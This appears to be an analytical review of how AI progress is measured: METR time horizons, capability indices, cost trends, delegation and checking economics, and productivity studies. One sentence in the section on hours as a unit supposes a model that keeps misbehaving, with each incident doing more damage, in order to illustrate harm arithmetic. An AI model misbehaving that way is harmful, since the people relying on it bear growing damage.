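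Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token fell about 40% a year, with an uncertainty interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, and prices did not fall from January 2026 onwards. Zhu's estimate is lower than Epoch's partly because it averages over models at every price, whereas Epoch's study assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model.

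The cost of a finished task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in the current one, because every interval includes both a rise and a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold decline.

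Falling prices and rising frontier costs can both be true, and together they determine the longest task that an agent can do for less than a person charges. Suppose that the hourly cost at the frontier grows at a continuous rate u, and that the cost of each capability then falls at a rate v. Each new horizon starts out further above the human price than the last and takes longer to come down. If the frontier horizon doubles every T months, the affordable horizon doubles every

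T·(1 + u/v) months

The affordable horizon still grows exponentially, but more slowly. If each year hourly costs at the frontier doubled and the cost of a fixed capability fell tenfold, a seven-month doubling time would become nine months. If the cost of a fixed capability fell only at Zhu's rate per token, the doubling time would be about 17 months. Ord would then be right that practical use keeps falling further behind METR's trend, though costs would stop the growth only if prices stopped falling. Nobody has yet measured u well enough to say how large the effect is.

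## Whether the acceleration depends on the scale of measurement

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work, and on that scale progress has been exponential. When the same models take a fixed test, their percentage scores level off. The shape of a progress chart depends as much on the unit of the vertical axis as on whether the horizontal axis shows compute or time.

### One series of models in five units

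Suppose that the per-step failure rate ε falls as C^(−0.5), where C is effective compute. The exponent is a round number close to the 0.454 that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured for the horizon. Each hundredfold increase in compute then cuts the failure rate tenfold. Engineers often describe such rates by counting nines, so that 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three:

number of nines = −log₁₀ ε

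| Compute | Steps correct | Failure rate | Nines | 50% step horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 2 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 693 steps | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 6,931 steps | 99% |

Step accuracy improves by less with each row, while the step horizon grows about tenfold per row, as a power law in compute. The number of nines rises by one per row, so it is linear in log compute. Success on the 100-step task rises sharply and then levels off near 100%. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, each row takes about 22 months, and the curves have the same shapes when plotted against time.

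Given any one of these columns, the step-horizon formula determines all the others. People who disagree about whether progress is slowing or exponential may therefore be looking at the same results.

Which column matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code after every few hours of work and wants fewer mistakes in that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible at a tolerable risk. The first engineer will notice less and less difference between new models, because the agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, while the second will keep gaining.

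### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues use this difference to ask whether a developer on a fixed budget can catch up with one whose spending grows every year. Better chips and algorithms help both, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the big spender. Let a and b be their yearly growth factors, with b > a > 1, and let P(C) be the score that a model reaches with compute C. They assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises. The measure is *meek* if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes, whatever the growth factors and the starting compute C₀:

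P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise it is *mighty*. The names come from the group's earlier argument that "meek models", trained on a constant budget, would inherit the earth.

Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit and the gap between them must close. An unbounded measure can also be meek, but only if it grows very slowly. If its growth is regular enough, it is meek exactly when P(C)/log log C tends to zero.

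This boundary follows from the logarithms of the two developers' compute, which are t·ln b + ln C₀ for the leader and t·ln a + ln C₀ for the other. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio approaches ln b/ln a. A second logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so the leader's advantage in log log C approaches a fixed size. On any scale that grows more slowly, such as the square root of log log C, the advantage shrinks toward zero. Few unbounded measures that people use are likely to grow that slowly, because squaring compute adds only about 0.69 to log log C. The number of nines and the time horizon both grow much faster, so they are mighty.

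Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's trend. They keep the doubling time at seven months and set the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both developers start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Each year, hardware improves 1.36-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold for both, while the frontier developer also triples its investment. The fixed-budget developer then follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formula gives these results:

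| Date | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 29 points |
| March 2029 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 40 points |
| March 2032 | 4,300 hours | 35 hours | 13 points |
| March 2035 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | 3 points |

The gap in horizon keeps widening, but the gap in success peaks at about 47 points around the start of 2028 and then closes. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the last frontier figure, about 77 years of full-time work, is only an extrapolation.

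By 2035, the fixed-budget developer has reached the level that the frontier passed five and a half years earlier, whether that level is measured as a success rate or a horizon. The unit affects only how much this delay seems to matter. On one-hour tasks, the fixed-budget model would fail 0.9% of the time and the frontier model 0.003%, which can be described as a gap of less than one percentage point or as a 250-fold difference in failures.

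The fixed-budget developer would fall further behind if the leading companies kept their best algorithms secret. Fogelson and colleagues say the long-run result holds as long as some progress is shared, but convergence could take a long time.

### Ratings in chess

Game players have long used linear, exponential and bounded measures of the same skill. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability

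γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

It works like a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as their strength and a single draw picks the winner. An Elo rating, the number that chess players usually quote, is the same strength on a logarithmic scale. On the standard scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. Ignoring draws, a chess program compares with a human opponent as follows:

| Elo lead over the human | Strength relative to the human | Chance of winning |
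|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of chess, Go and several simpler board games in which Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Strength therefore follows a power law in compute, while the chance of beating a given human levels off. A program on a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so more compute barely helps someone who only wants to win against people. In a contest between programs, a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning at any level, so further improvement still helps a program beat its rivals.

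In one of the studies, playing strength, measured in Elo against perfect play, eventually stopped rising as programs used more compute during the game.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates language models in a similar way, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method. Each model has a capability M, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope w:

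score = 1/(1 + e^(−w·(M − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every benchmark, because models that took several link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

The fit would be equally good if every capability and difficulty score increased by the same amount, or if all the scores were multiplied by a constant and the slopes divided by it. The zero point and unit size are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum.

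Rearranging the formula shows what a point means:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = w·(M − D)

Each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, which differs between benchmarks, just as each extra Elo point multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent. If ten points triple the odds on some test, models at ten-point intervals might score 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. Near the top, the odds are roughly one divided by the failure rate, so the index, much like a count of nines in the success rate, rises by about the same amount each time the failure rate falls tenfold.

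This is why the index can rise in a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·M − 4.58)

M in this formula is in the paper's original units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart, so a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the published scale. Epoch AI estimated roughly five points when the index launched, and Naam reports the same figure for the 80% horizon.

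The table below combines Epoch AI's scores with METR's horizons. The last column shows the success rates those horizons imply on four-minute tasks, using the slope that Fogelson and colleagues assumed.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | Implied success on four-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 60 minutes | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 97% |
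| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 12 hours | 99% |

Across these four models, the horizon grew about 200-fold and the ECI rose by 29 points, while most of the gain on four-minute tasks came between the first and second models.

The trends over time are also consistent. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At five points per doubling, the horizon should double every 130 days. METR's fit gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, though only 89 days for those released since 2024.

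Compute provides another check. Ho and colleagues found that, within a model family, capability M rises linearly with the log of compute C, as M = k·ln C + constant. Substituting this into the horizon formula makes the horizon proportional to C^(3.69·k). For Llama 3.1, k is 0.12, so the exponent is 0.44, close to the 0.454 that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found. For the two older Llama families, the exponent is 0.66 and 0.74. The close match for Llama 3.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on that family and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of their own result for it.

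The choice of scale can also affect how people react to a single model. When METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, some commentators panicked. Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. Going from 12 to 16 hours is less than half a doubling, or about two ECI points, which is roughly the uncertainty in one model's score.

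The scale reduces all abilities to one number, which hides differences between them. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Equal steps on the scale also represent only equal changes in the odds of passing tests. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

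The steady rise may also be speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A straight line rising 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini would have reached only about 167. One record can't show a lasting change of pace, and scores can shift when Epoch AI refits its model.

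### Whether acceleration is only an effect of units

Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, as taking the logarithm of the time horizon does. Whether progress is exponential therefore depends on the unit of measurement as well as on the models, and exponential progress alone doesn't show that anything has sped up.

Changing the unit of measurement can bend a progress curve gradually, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of pace. Let x(t) be progress over time in one unit, and let f be a smooth, increasing function that converts it to another. By the chain rule, the slope in the new unit is f′(x)·x′(t). The factor f′(x) is the same just before and just after the pace changes, so if the pace doubles in one unit, it doubles in the other.

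Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the rate of frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95. On the published ECI scale, Epoch AI reports a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Exponential growth in the time horizon appears as a constant rate on the ECI, so this rise implies that the horizon grew faster than its earlier exponential trend.

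METR's horizons show a similar break, but Epoch AI dates it to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at only 40%. If the two measures tracked one ability in different units, the date and size should match. Either the data are too noisy to locate the break, or the two sets of tasks measure somewhat different things. The method used by Ho and colleagues also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

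Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data and comparing how well they predicted later models. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

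The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. The break in 2024 was therefore probably real in those fields, but it is weak evidence about work in general.

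A newer dispute concerns Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report.

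The choice of models and tests matters more than the choice of units. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. The speed-up becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index at the top of the scale.

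### When hours of work are the right unit

A unit is preferable for a given purpose if equal steps on it are worth equal amounts. If value is proportional to hours of human work, for example, then exponential growth in hours means exponential growth in value, and the flat curve of percentage scores is misleading.

Hours can measure the value of a task if a customer would otherwise pay a person by the hour for the same result, two one-hour tasks are worth as much as one two-hour task, and the price of an hour doesn't fall as AI does more of the work. Completing a ten-hour task is then worth ten times as much as completing a one-hour task. These conditions don't determine how much work of each length exists.

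Benchmark hours must also correspond to workplace hours. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant ratio would not weaken the case for acceleration, because dividing an exponential by 40 does not change its doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that real hours are growing more slowly than benchmark hours.

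A task's difficulty also doesn't always match how long it takes. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A horizon averaged over such work could lengthen just because the share of monitoring grew. Lee points out that many jobs don't divide into separate tasks, because the goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

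In other cases value isn't proportional to hours even if the measurement is perfect. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a contract that goes entirely to the best-performing model, however small its lead. Some dangerous abilities, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, may do most of their harm once a model reaches a certain level, with further improvement mattering less. Restricting a rival's access to chips would only delay the rival in reaching that level, but it could preserve a lead in an ability that has no ceiling.

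Harm can grow even as the failure rate falls. If a model misbehaves half as often each year but each incident does three times as much damage as the year before, the expected harm rises by 50% a year.

METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only on budgets below this horizon. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speed-up, but called this figure very uncertain.

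Six models started from a highly optimised entry and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. Dollars are closer than hours to what a buyer cares about, but these results can't yet give a doubling time, because the lowest horizon is zero.

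## How longer tasks turn into human time saved

When a model attempts a task that would take a person four hours, it saves less than four hours on average, because someone has to check the result and redo the work if it is wrong. The total time saved also depends on how much of people's work the model can do.

### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a task takes a person t hours. An AI agent attempts it and succeeds with probability p. The person spends v hours checking the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand. On average this takes v + (1 − p)·t hours, so delegation saves

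t − [v + (1 − p)·t] = p·t − v

This is positive only if p is above v/t, the ratio of checking time to working time. For a four-hour task that takes 20 minutes to check, the agent needs to succeed only 8% of the time. If checking takes two hours, it must succeed more than half the time.

| Chance of success | Saved per task, with 20 minutes of checking | Saved per task, with 2 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
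| 5% | −8 minutes | −1 hour 48 minutes |
| 30% | 52 minutes | −48 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 2 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100% | 3 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours |

People who know these odds won't delegate a task when they expect to lose time, so they save nothing until the model reaches the threshold. If checking takes two hours, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% saves them no time, while raising it from 50% to 80% saves over an hour per task. A steadily improving model can therefore seem useless for a long time and then quickly become useful. Beyond the threshold, each extra percentage point saves the same 2.4 minutes, so this acceleration happens only once for each kind of task.

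*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied almost the same formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, so the threshold was 27%. An attempt counted as a success if expert graders preferred it to a professional's work.

| Model | Success rate | Speed without review, relative to a professional | Speed with review and rework |
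|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o worked 327 times as fast as a professional, but delegating to it would lose about an hour per task because it was below the threshold. Retrying doesn't change the threshold. If attempts are independent, retrying GPT-5 until it succeeds is 1.39 times as fast as doing the task by hand, while retrying GPT-4o until it succeeds takes more than twice as long as working by hand.

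These speeds are calculated from averages, not measured by timing people using the models. The standard for success was also strict. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were worse than that. If professionals redid only the worst work, GPT-5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts the possible range at 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how long failed work takes to fix.

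### Errors that checking misses

The formula above assumes that checking catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure costs c hours later, delegation saves

p·t − v − (1 − p)·m·(c − t)

The last term subtracts t from c because the person doesn't redo work that seems correct. Suppose the 20-minute check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 40 hours to fix. The agent must then succeed on 52% of attempts for delegation to save time, up from 8%.

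Delegation can also change the quality of the finished work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts delegated work as successful if the AI gets it right, or if the person catches the error and then does the task correctly. If a person succeeds 95% of the time and the AI 80%, delegation gives better results than the person working alone only if checking catches at least 79% of the AI's errors.

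Lijo calculates how long a person should spend checking. In his model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If drafts contain an error with probability q, the best checking time is

V = κ·ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = κ/(c − R)

where R is the time to repair an error that the person catches and c the cost of one that gets through, both in minutes. If q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. A person should spend about 12 minutes checking if 10% of drafts are wrong, under a minute if 1% are wrong, and no time at all below 0.85%.

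As the model improves, the person checks less, and errors keep getting through at the same rate of 0.85%. Better models therefore make the work faster but no more accurate until people can stop checking altogether. To be 95% confident that they can stop, people would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Trusting a model too much can look like a gain in productivity. If the person in this example believes the model makes a tenth as many errors as it really does, they spend about 12 minutes less checking each task, but the missed errors take up so much time that the total loss is 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could look up company figures in financial filings. He planted an error in 30% of the draft briefs. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of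 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. He used only one reviewer model and wrote the costs into its prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

Time savings therefore depend on the model's reliability and how easy its work is to check, as well as on its 50% horizon. A model that succeeds half the time can save hours on work that is easy to check. But it must succeed more than 99% of the time for people to stop checking, as in Lijo's example. The 99% horizon is six to ten doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which is a lag of three and a half to six years if horizons double every seven months.

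### Checking once instead of ten times

A person may need to check an AI model's work ten times across ten one-hour tasks, but only once for a single ten-hour task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of automation on this difference. For example, a data scientist might ask a model to run an analysis and draft the report, then check only the report. Adding a step to such a chain makes the whole chain less likely to succeed but doesn't add another check.

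The table below shows hours saved on a job of ten one-hour steps, if each check takes half an hour and a person who finds an error redoes every step since the last check.

| Success rate per step | Check after every step | Check after every five steps | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
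| 99.9% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

Someone who checks every step can save at most five hours. A more reliable agent saves more time by making it worthwhile to check less often. Demirer and colleagues point out that a firm's best arrangement changes at particular levels of AI quality, so improvements between those levels may have little effect.

They also find some evidence that people use AI in this way. The steps people give to AI are next to each other more often than chance would predict. When the steps suited to AI are scattered through a workflow, people use AI for fewer of them. The team had to use a language model to put the steps in order for most occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

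### Adding up tasks of different lengths

The total time saved is the sum of p·t − v over all the tasks worth delegating. Suppose that an agent's hazard rate is constant and that checking takes a fixed share ρ of a task's length. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, delegation then pays on tasks up to a length of

h·log₂(1/ρ)

The length of the longest task worth delegating equals the horizon if checking takes half as long as the work. It is about 1.9 times the horizon if checking takes 27% as long, as in GDPval. If ρ stays the same, doubling the horizon doubles this length.

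Tadepalli simplifies further by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He cites Ord's half-life model as a basis, since it implies a single maximum task length for any given success rate. But the workplace survey by Mertens and colleagues found that success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a real model would fail at many short tasks and complete some long ones. Still, the assumption reduces the problem to estimating how much work consists of tasks longer than the horizon.

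Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than t is

(t₀/t)^a

for lengths above some starting point t₀. The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means more very long tasks. Each long task also contains more hours than a short one, so the share of working hours in tasks longer than t falls more slowly, as (t₀/t)^(a−1). The index for hours is therefore one less than the index for tasks.

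Tadepalli estimates an index of about 1.31, with a range from 0.52 to 1.87. This index is for hours, so each doubling of the horizon brings about 60% of the remaining hours within reach (1 − 2^(−1.31)). Someone who mistook it for an index of task counts would calculate an index of 0.31 for hours and conclude that each doubling brings 60% of the remaining tasks within reach but only 19% of the hours in them.

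Weighting tasks by time also changes estimates of how exposed whole occupations are to AI. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) multiplies how often workers do each task by how long it takes. Compared with counting tasks, this lowers the measured exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. It also replaces or reorders 11 of the 25 occupations that researchers most often rank at the top.

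### How solid the tail index is

Tadepalli used the 96 tasks in METR's suite for which people had recorded successful times, leaving out the very shortest. Half of them take less than about 25 minutes. The 15 tasks that take more than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. He fitted the tail to these 15, the longest of which took 18.5 hours.

Other data and methods give quite different answers. The last two rows below show his indices for task counts minus one, which should equal the indices for hours if the distribution is exactly Pareto.

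| Tasks used | Index for hours | Remaining hours brought within reach by each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over one hour | 0.52 | 30% |
| METR tasks over four hours (main estimate) | 1.31 | 60% |
| Open-source programming jobs over four hours | 1.87 | 73% |
| METR tasks over four hours, from counts | 0.74 | 40% |
| GDPval tasks over eight hours, from counts | 0.34 | 21% |

The second and fourth rows use the same 15 tasks, so they would agree if the tail were Pareto. A likely reason for the gap is that METR has few timings for very long tasks. Leaving out a few 100-hour tasks hardly changes the task count but removes many hours, which makes the index for hours too high. The programming jobs have the same problem, because the researchers asked developers for jobs of no more than two hours. So the true effect of each doubling is probably smaller than 60%, although no dataset represents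 work as a whole.

An index below 1 for task counts causes a further problem. Tadepalli finds 0.76 for METR tasks over one hour. If the tail went on forever with that index, the total hours would be infinite, and a model with any finite horizon could do practically none of them. The calculation therefore needs a maximum task length. With a maximum of 2,000 hours, about a working year, a horizon of eight hours covers 12% of the hours in tasks over one hour, and a horizon of 16 hours covers 18%. Each doubling adds more than the last, and the final one, from 1,000 to 2,000 hours, adds 18 percentage points. Progress accelerates until nothing is left to automate. (Tadepalli's low value of 0.52 needs no such maximum, because it is already an index for hours.)

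### Time saved and output per human hour

The share of time saved can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off. But if people need only a fraction 1 − s of the original hours to produce the same output, their output per hour rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

which has no ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% saved adds only one percentage point, but it halves the human time needed and doubles output per human hour.

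The table starts with a four-hour horizon and 74% of hours out of reach, as in METR's tasks, and uses Tadepalli's main estimate of the index. The last column also includes time spent checking the delegated work, which takes 5% as long as the work itself.

| Time horizon | Share of time saved, without checking | Output per human hour, without checking | Output per human hour, with 5% checking |
|---|---|---|---|
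| 4 hours | 26% | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 8 hours | 70% | 3.4× | 3.0× |
| 16 hours | 88% | 8.3× | 6.1× |
| 32 hours | 95% | 21× | 10× |
| 64 hours | 98% | 51× | 15× |
| 128 hours | 99.2% | 127× | 17× |

If people don't check the AI's work, output per human hour grows about 2.5-fold each time the horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every seven months, output per human hour doubles about every five. It also accelerates when plotted against the logarithm of compute, though each added unit of compute still raises it by less than the one before. With the elasticity measured on Llama and Qwen, it would grow as C^0.59, where C is effective compute, so ten times the compute would give about four times the output per human hour.

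The last column grows almost as fast at first but can never pass 20. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a share s of the work and people spend a fraction ρ of the original time checking it, output per human hour is

1/[(1 − s) + ρ·s]

and can't exceed 1/ρ even when s reaches 100%. GDPval's review times would cap the gain at 3.7 times, however capable the model. Growth can then continue only if checking gets faster too, for example because software tests the results or because models become reliable enough that people stop checking.

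### Work that AI doesn't take over

Amdahl's law also applies to work that AI never does. If 5% of hours always require a person, output per human hour can't rise more than 20-fold. Using a Pareto tail means assuming that this share keeps shrinking towards zero as horizons lengthen, but some tasks are out of reach for reasons other than length. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, mention running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Neither takes very long, so a longer horizon wouldn't automate either.

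Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because an economy needs many kinds of work and a surplus of one can't fully replace another. They describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by a factor of

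(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work might account for a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18%.

Those gains are small partly because the formula keeps the amount of other work fixed. Automating a third of the economy would also free the people who do that work now. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the amount of work done on those tasks would rise by half. GDP would then rise by nearly 80% instead of 18%. Retraining a programmer as a nurse or an electrician takes years, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and move towards the higher one.

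In Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI follows past patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and every task can eventually be done without people, growth becomes explosive around 2060. If some tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

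*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to this view of weak links. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that large gains must wait until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

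The disagreement is largely about how quickly the share of work that requires people shrinks. If that share keeps falling by a constant percentage, output per human hour can grow exponentially despite weak links, but if it stops falling, growth slows no matter how long the time horizon becomes. METR's trend can't show which will happen, because its suite contains only tasks that people can do on a computer and software can score.

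In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations of self-sustaining AI research, efficiency was a tighter limit than the share of tasks that AI can do.

### Tasks that people take on because they are cheap

The calculations above assume that people do the same tasks with AI as they did without it. In practice they do more of whatever has become cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the resulting productivity gain, or uplift:

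uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose someone works 40 hours a week, spending 20 hours on ten reports and 20 on other work. If AI halves the time needed for a report, the same work takes 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.33. If the person uses the saved time to write ten more reports, they do work in 40 hours that would have taken 60 without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The true gain in value is somewhere in between. The person could have written more reports before but chose not to, so the extra ones are probably worth less than the two hours each would have taken.

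The gap can be enormous for what Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*, which people would rarely or never have done when they took longer. Suppose an interactive chart used to take five hours and now takes six minutes, and someone who never made one before now makes ten a week. Comparing the old and new times gives an apparent saving of 49 hours a week, more than the person's entire working week. But the person now spends an extra hour a week making charts, and each chart may be worth only a few minutes more than the time it takes to make.

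## What studies of human time saved have found

Asking how long work would have taken without AI can greatly exaggerate the time saved. A better method is to time similar people doing the same work with different models or without AI. Such studies have found savings far smaller than the growth in time horizons might suggest, and in one, people worked more slowly with AI.

### Giving workers stronger and weaker models

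*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the most direct test of how better models affect working time. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated six short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, the first without AI. Bonuses for high grades could more than double their pay.

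Translators without AI took ten minutes per text, and those with a model took about seven, or 31% less. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 51 seconds, which Merali reports as a 12.3% saving. When Merali fitted the logarithm of time instead, the saving was about 9%. Grades also rose by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved 21% per tenfold increase, compared with only 5% for those who had been fast.

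In a second paper with the same title, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included rewriting a report on investing in Greece, analysing a statistical test and drawing up a project timetable. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5, according to Merali's summary post, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

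The headline result is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. However, the calculation counts people without AI as having a model from November 2022. If every model saved the same 10%, people with AI would be faster and have later model dates, so the calculation would still show time falling from year to year. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having any model at all rather than a newer one.

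The analysis by compute avoids this problem because it includes only people with AI. It shows a time saving of about 6% per tenfold increase in compute, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from a 16% saving to a 6% loss. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that split.

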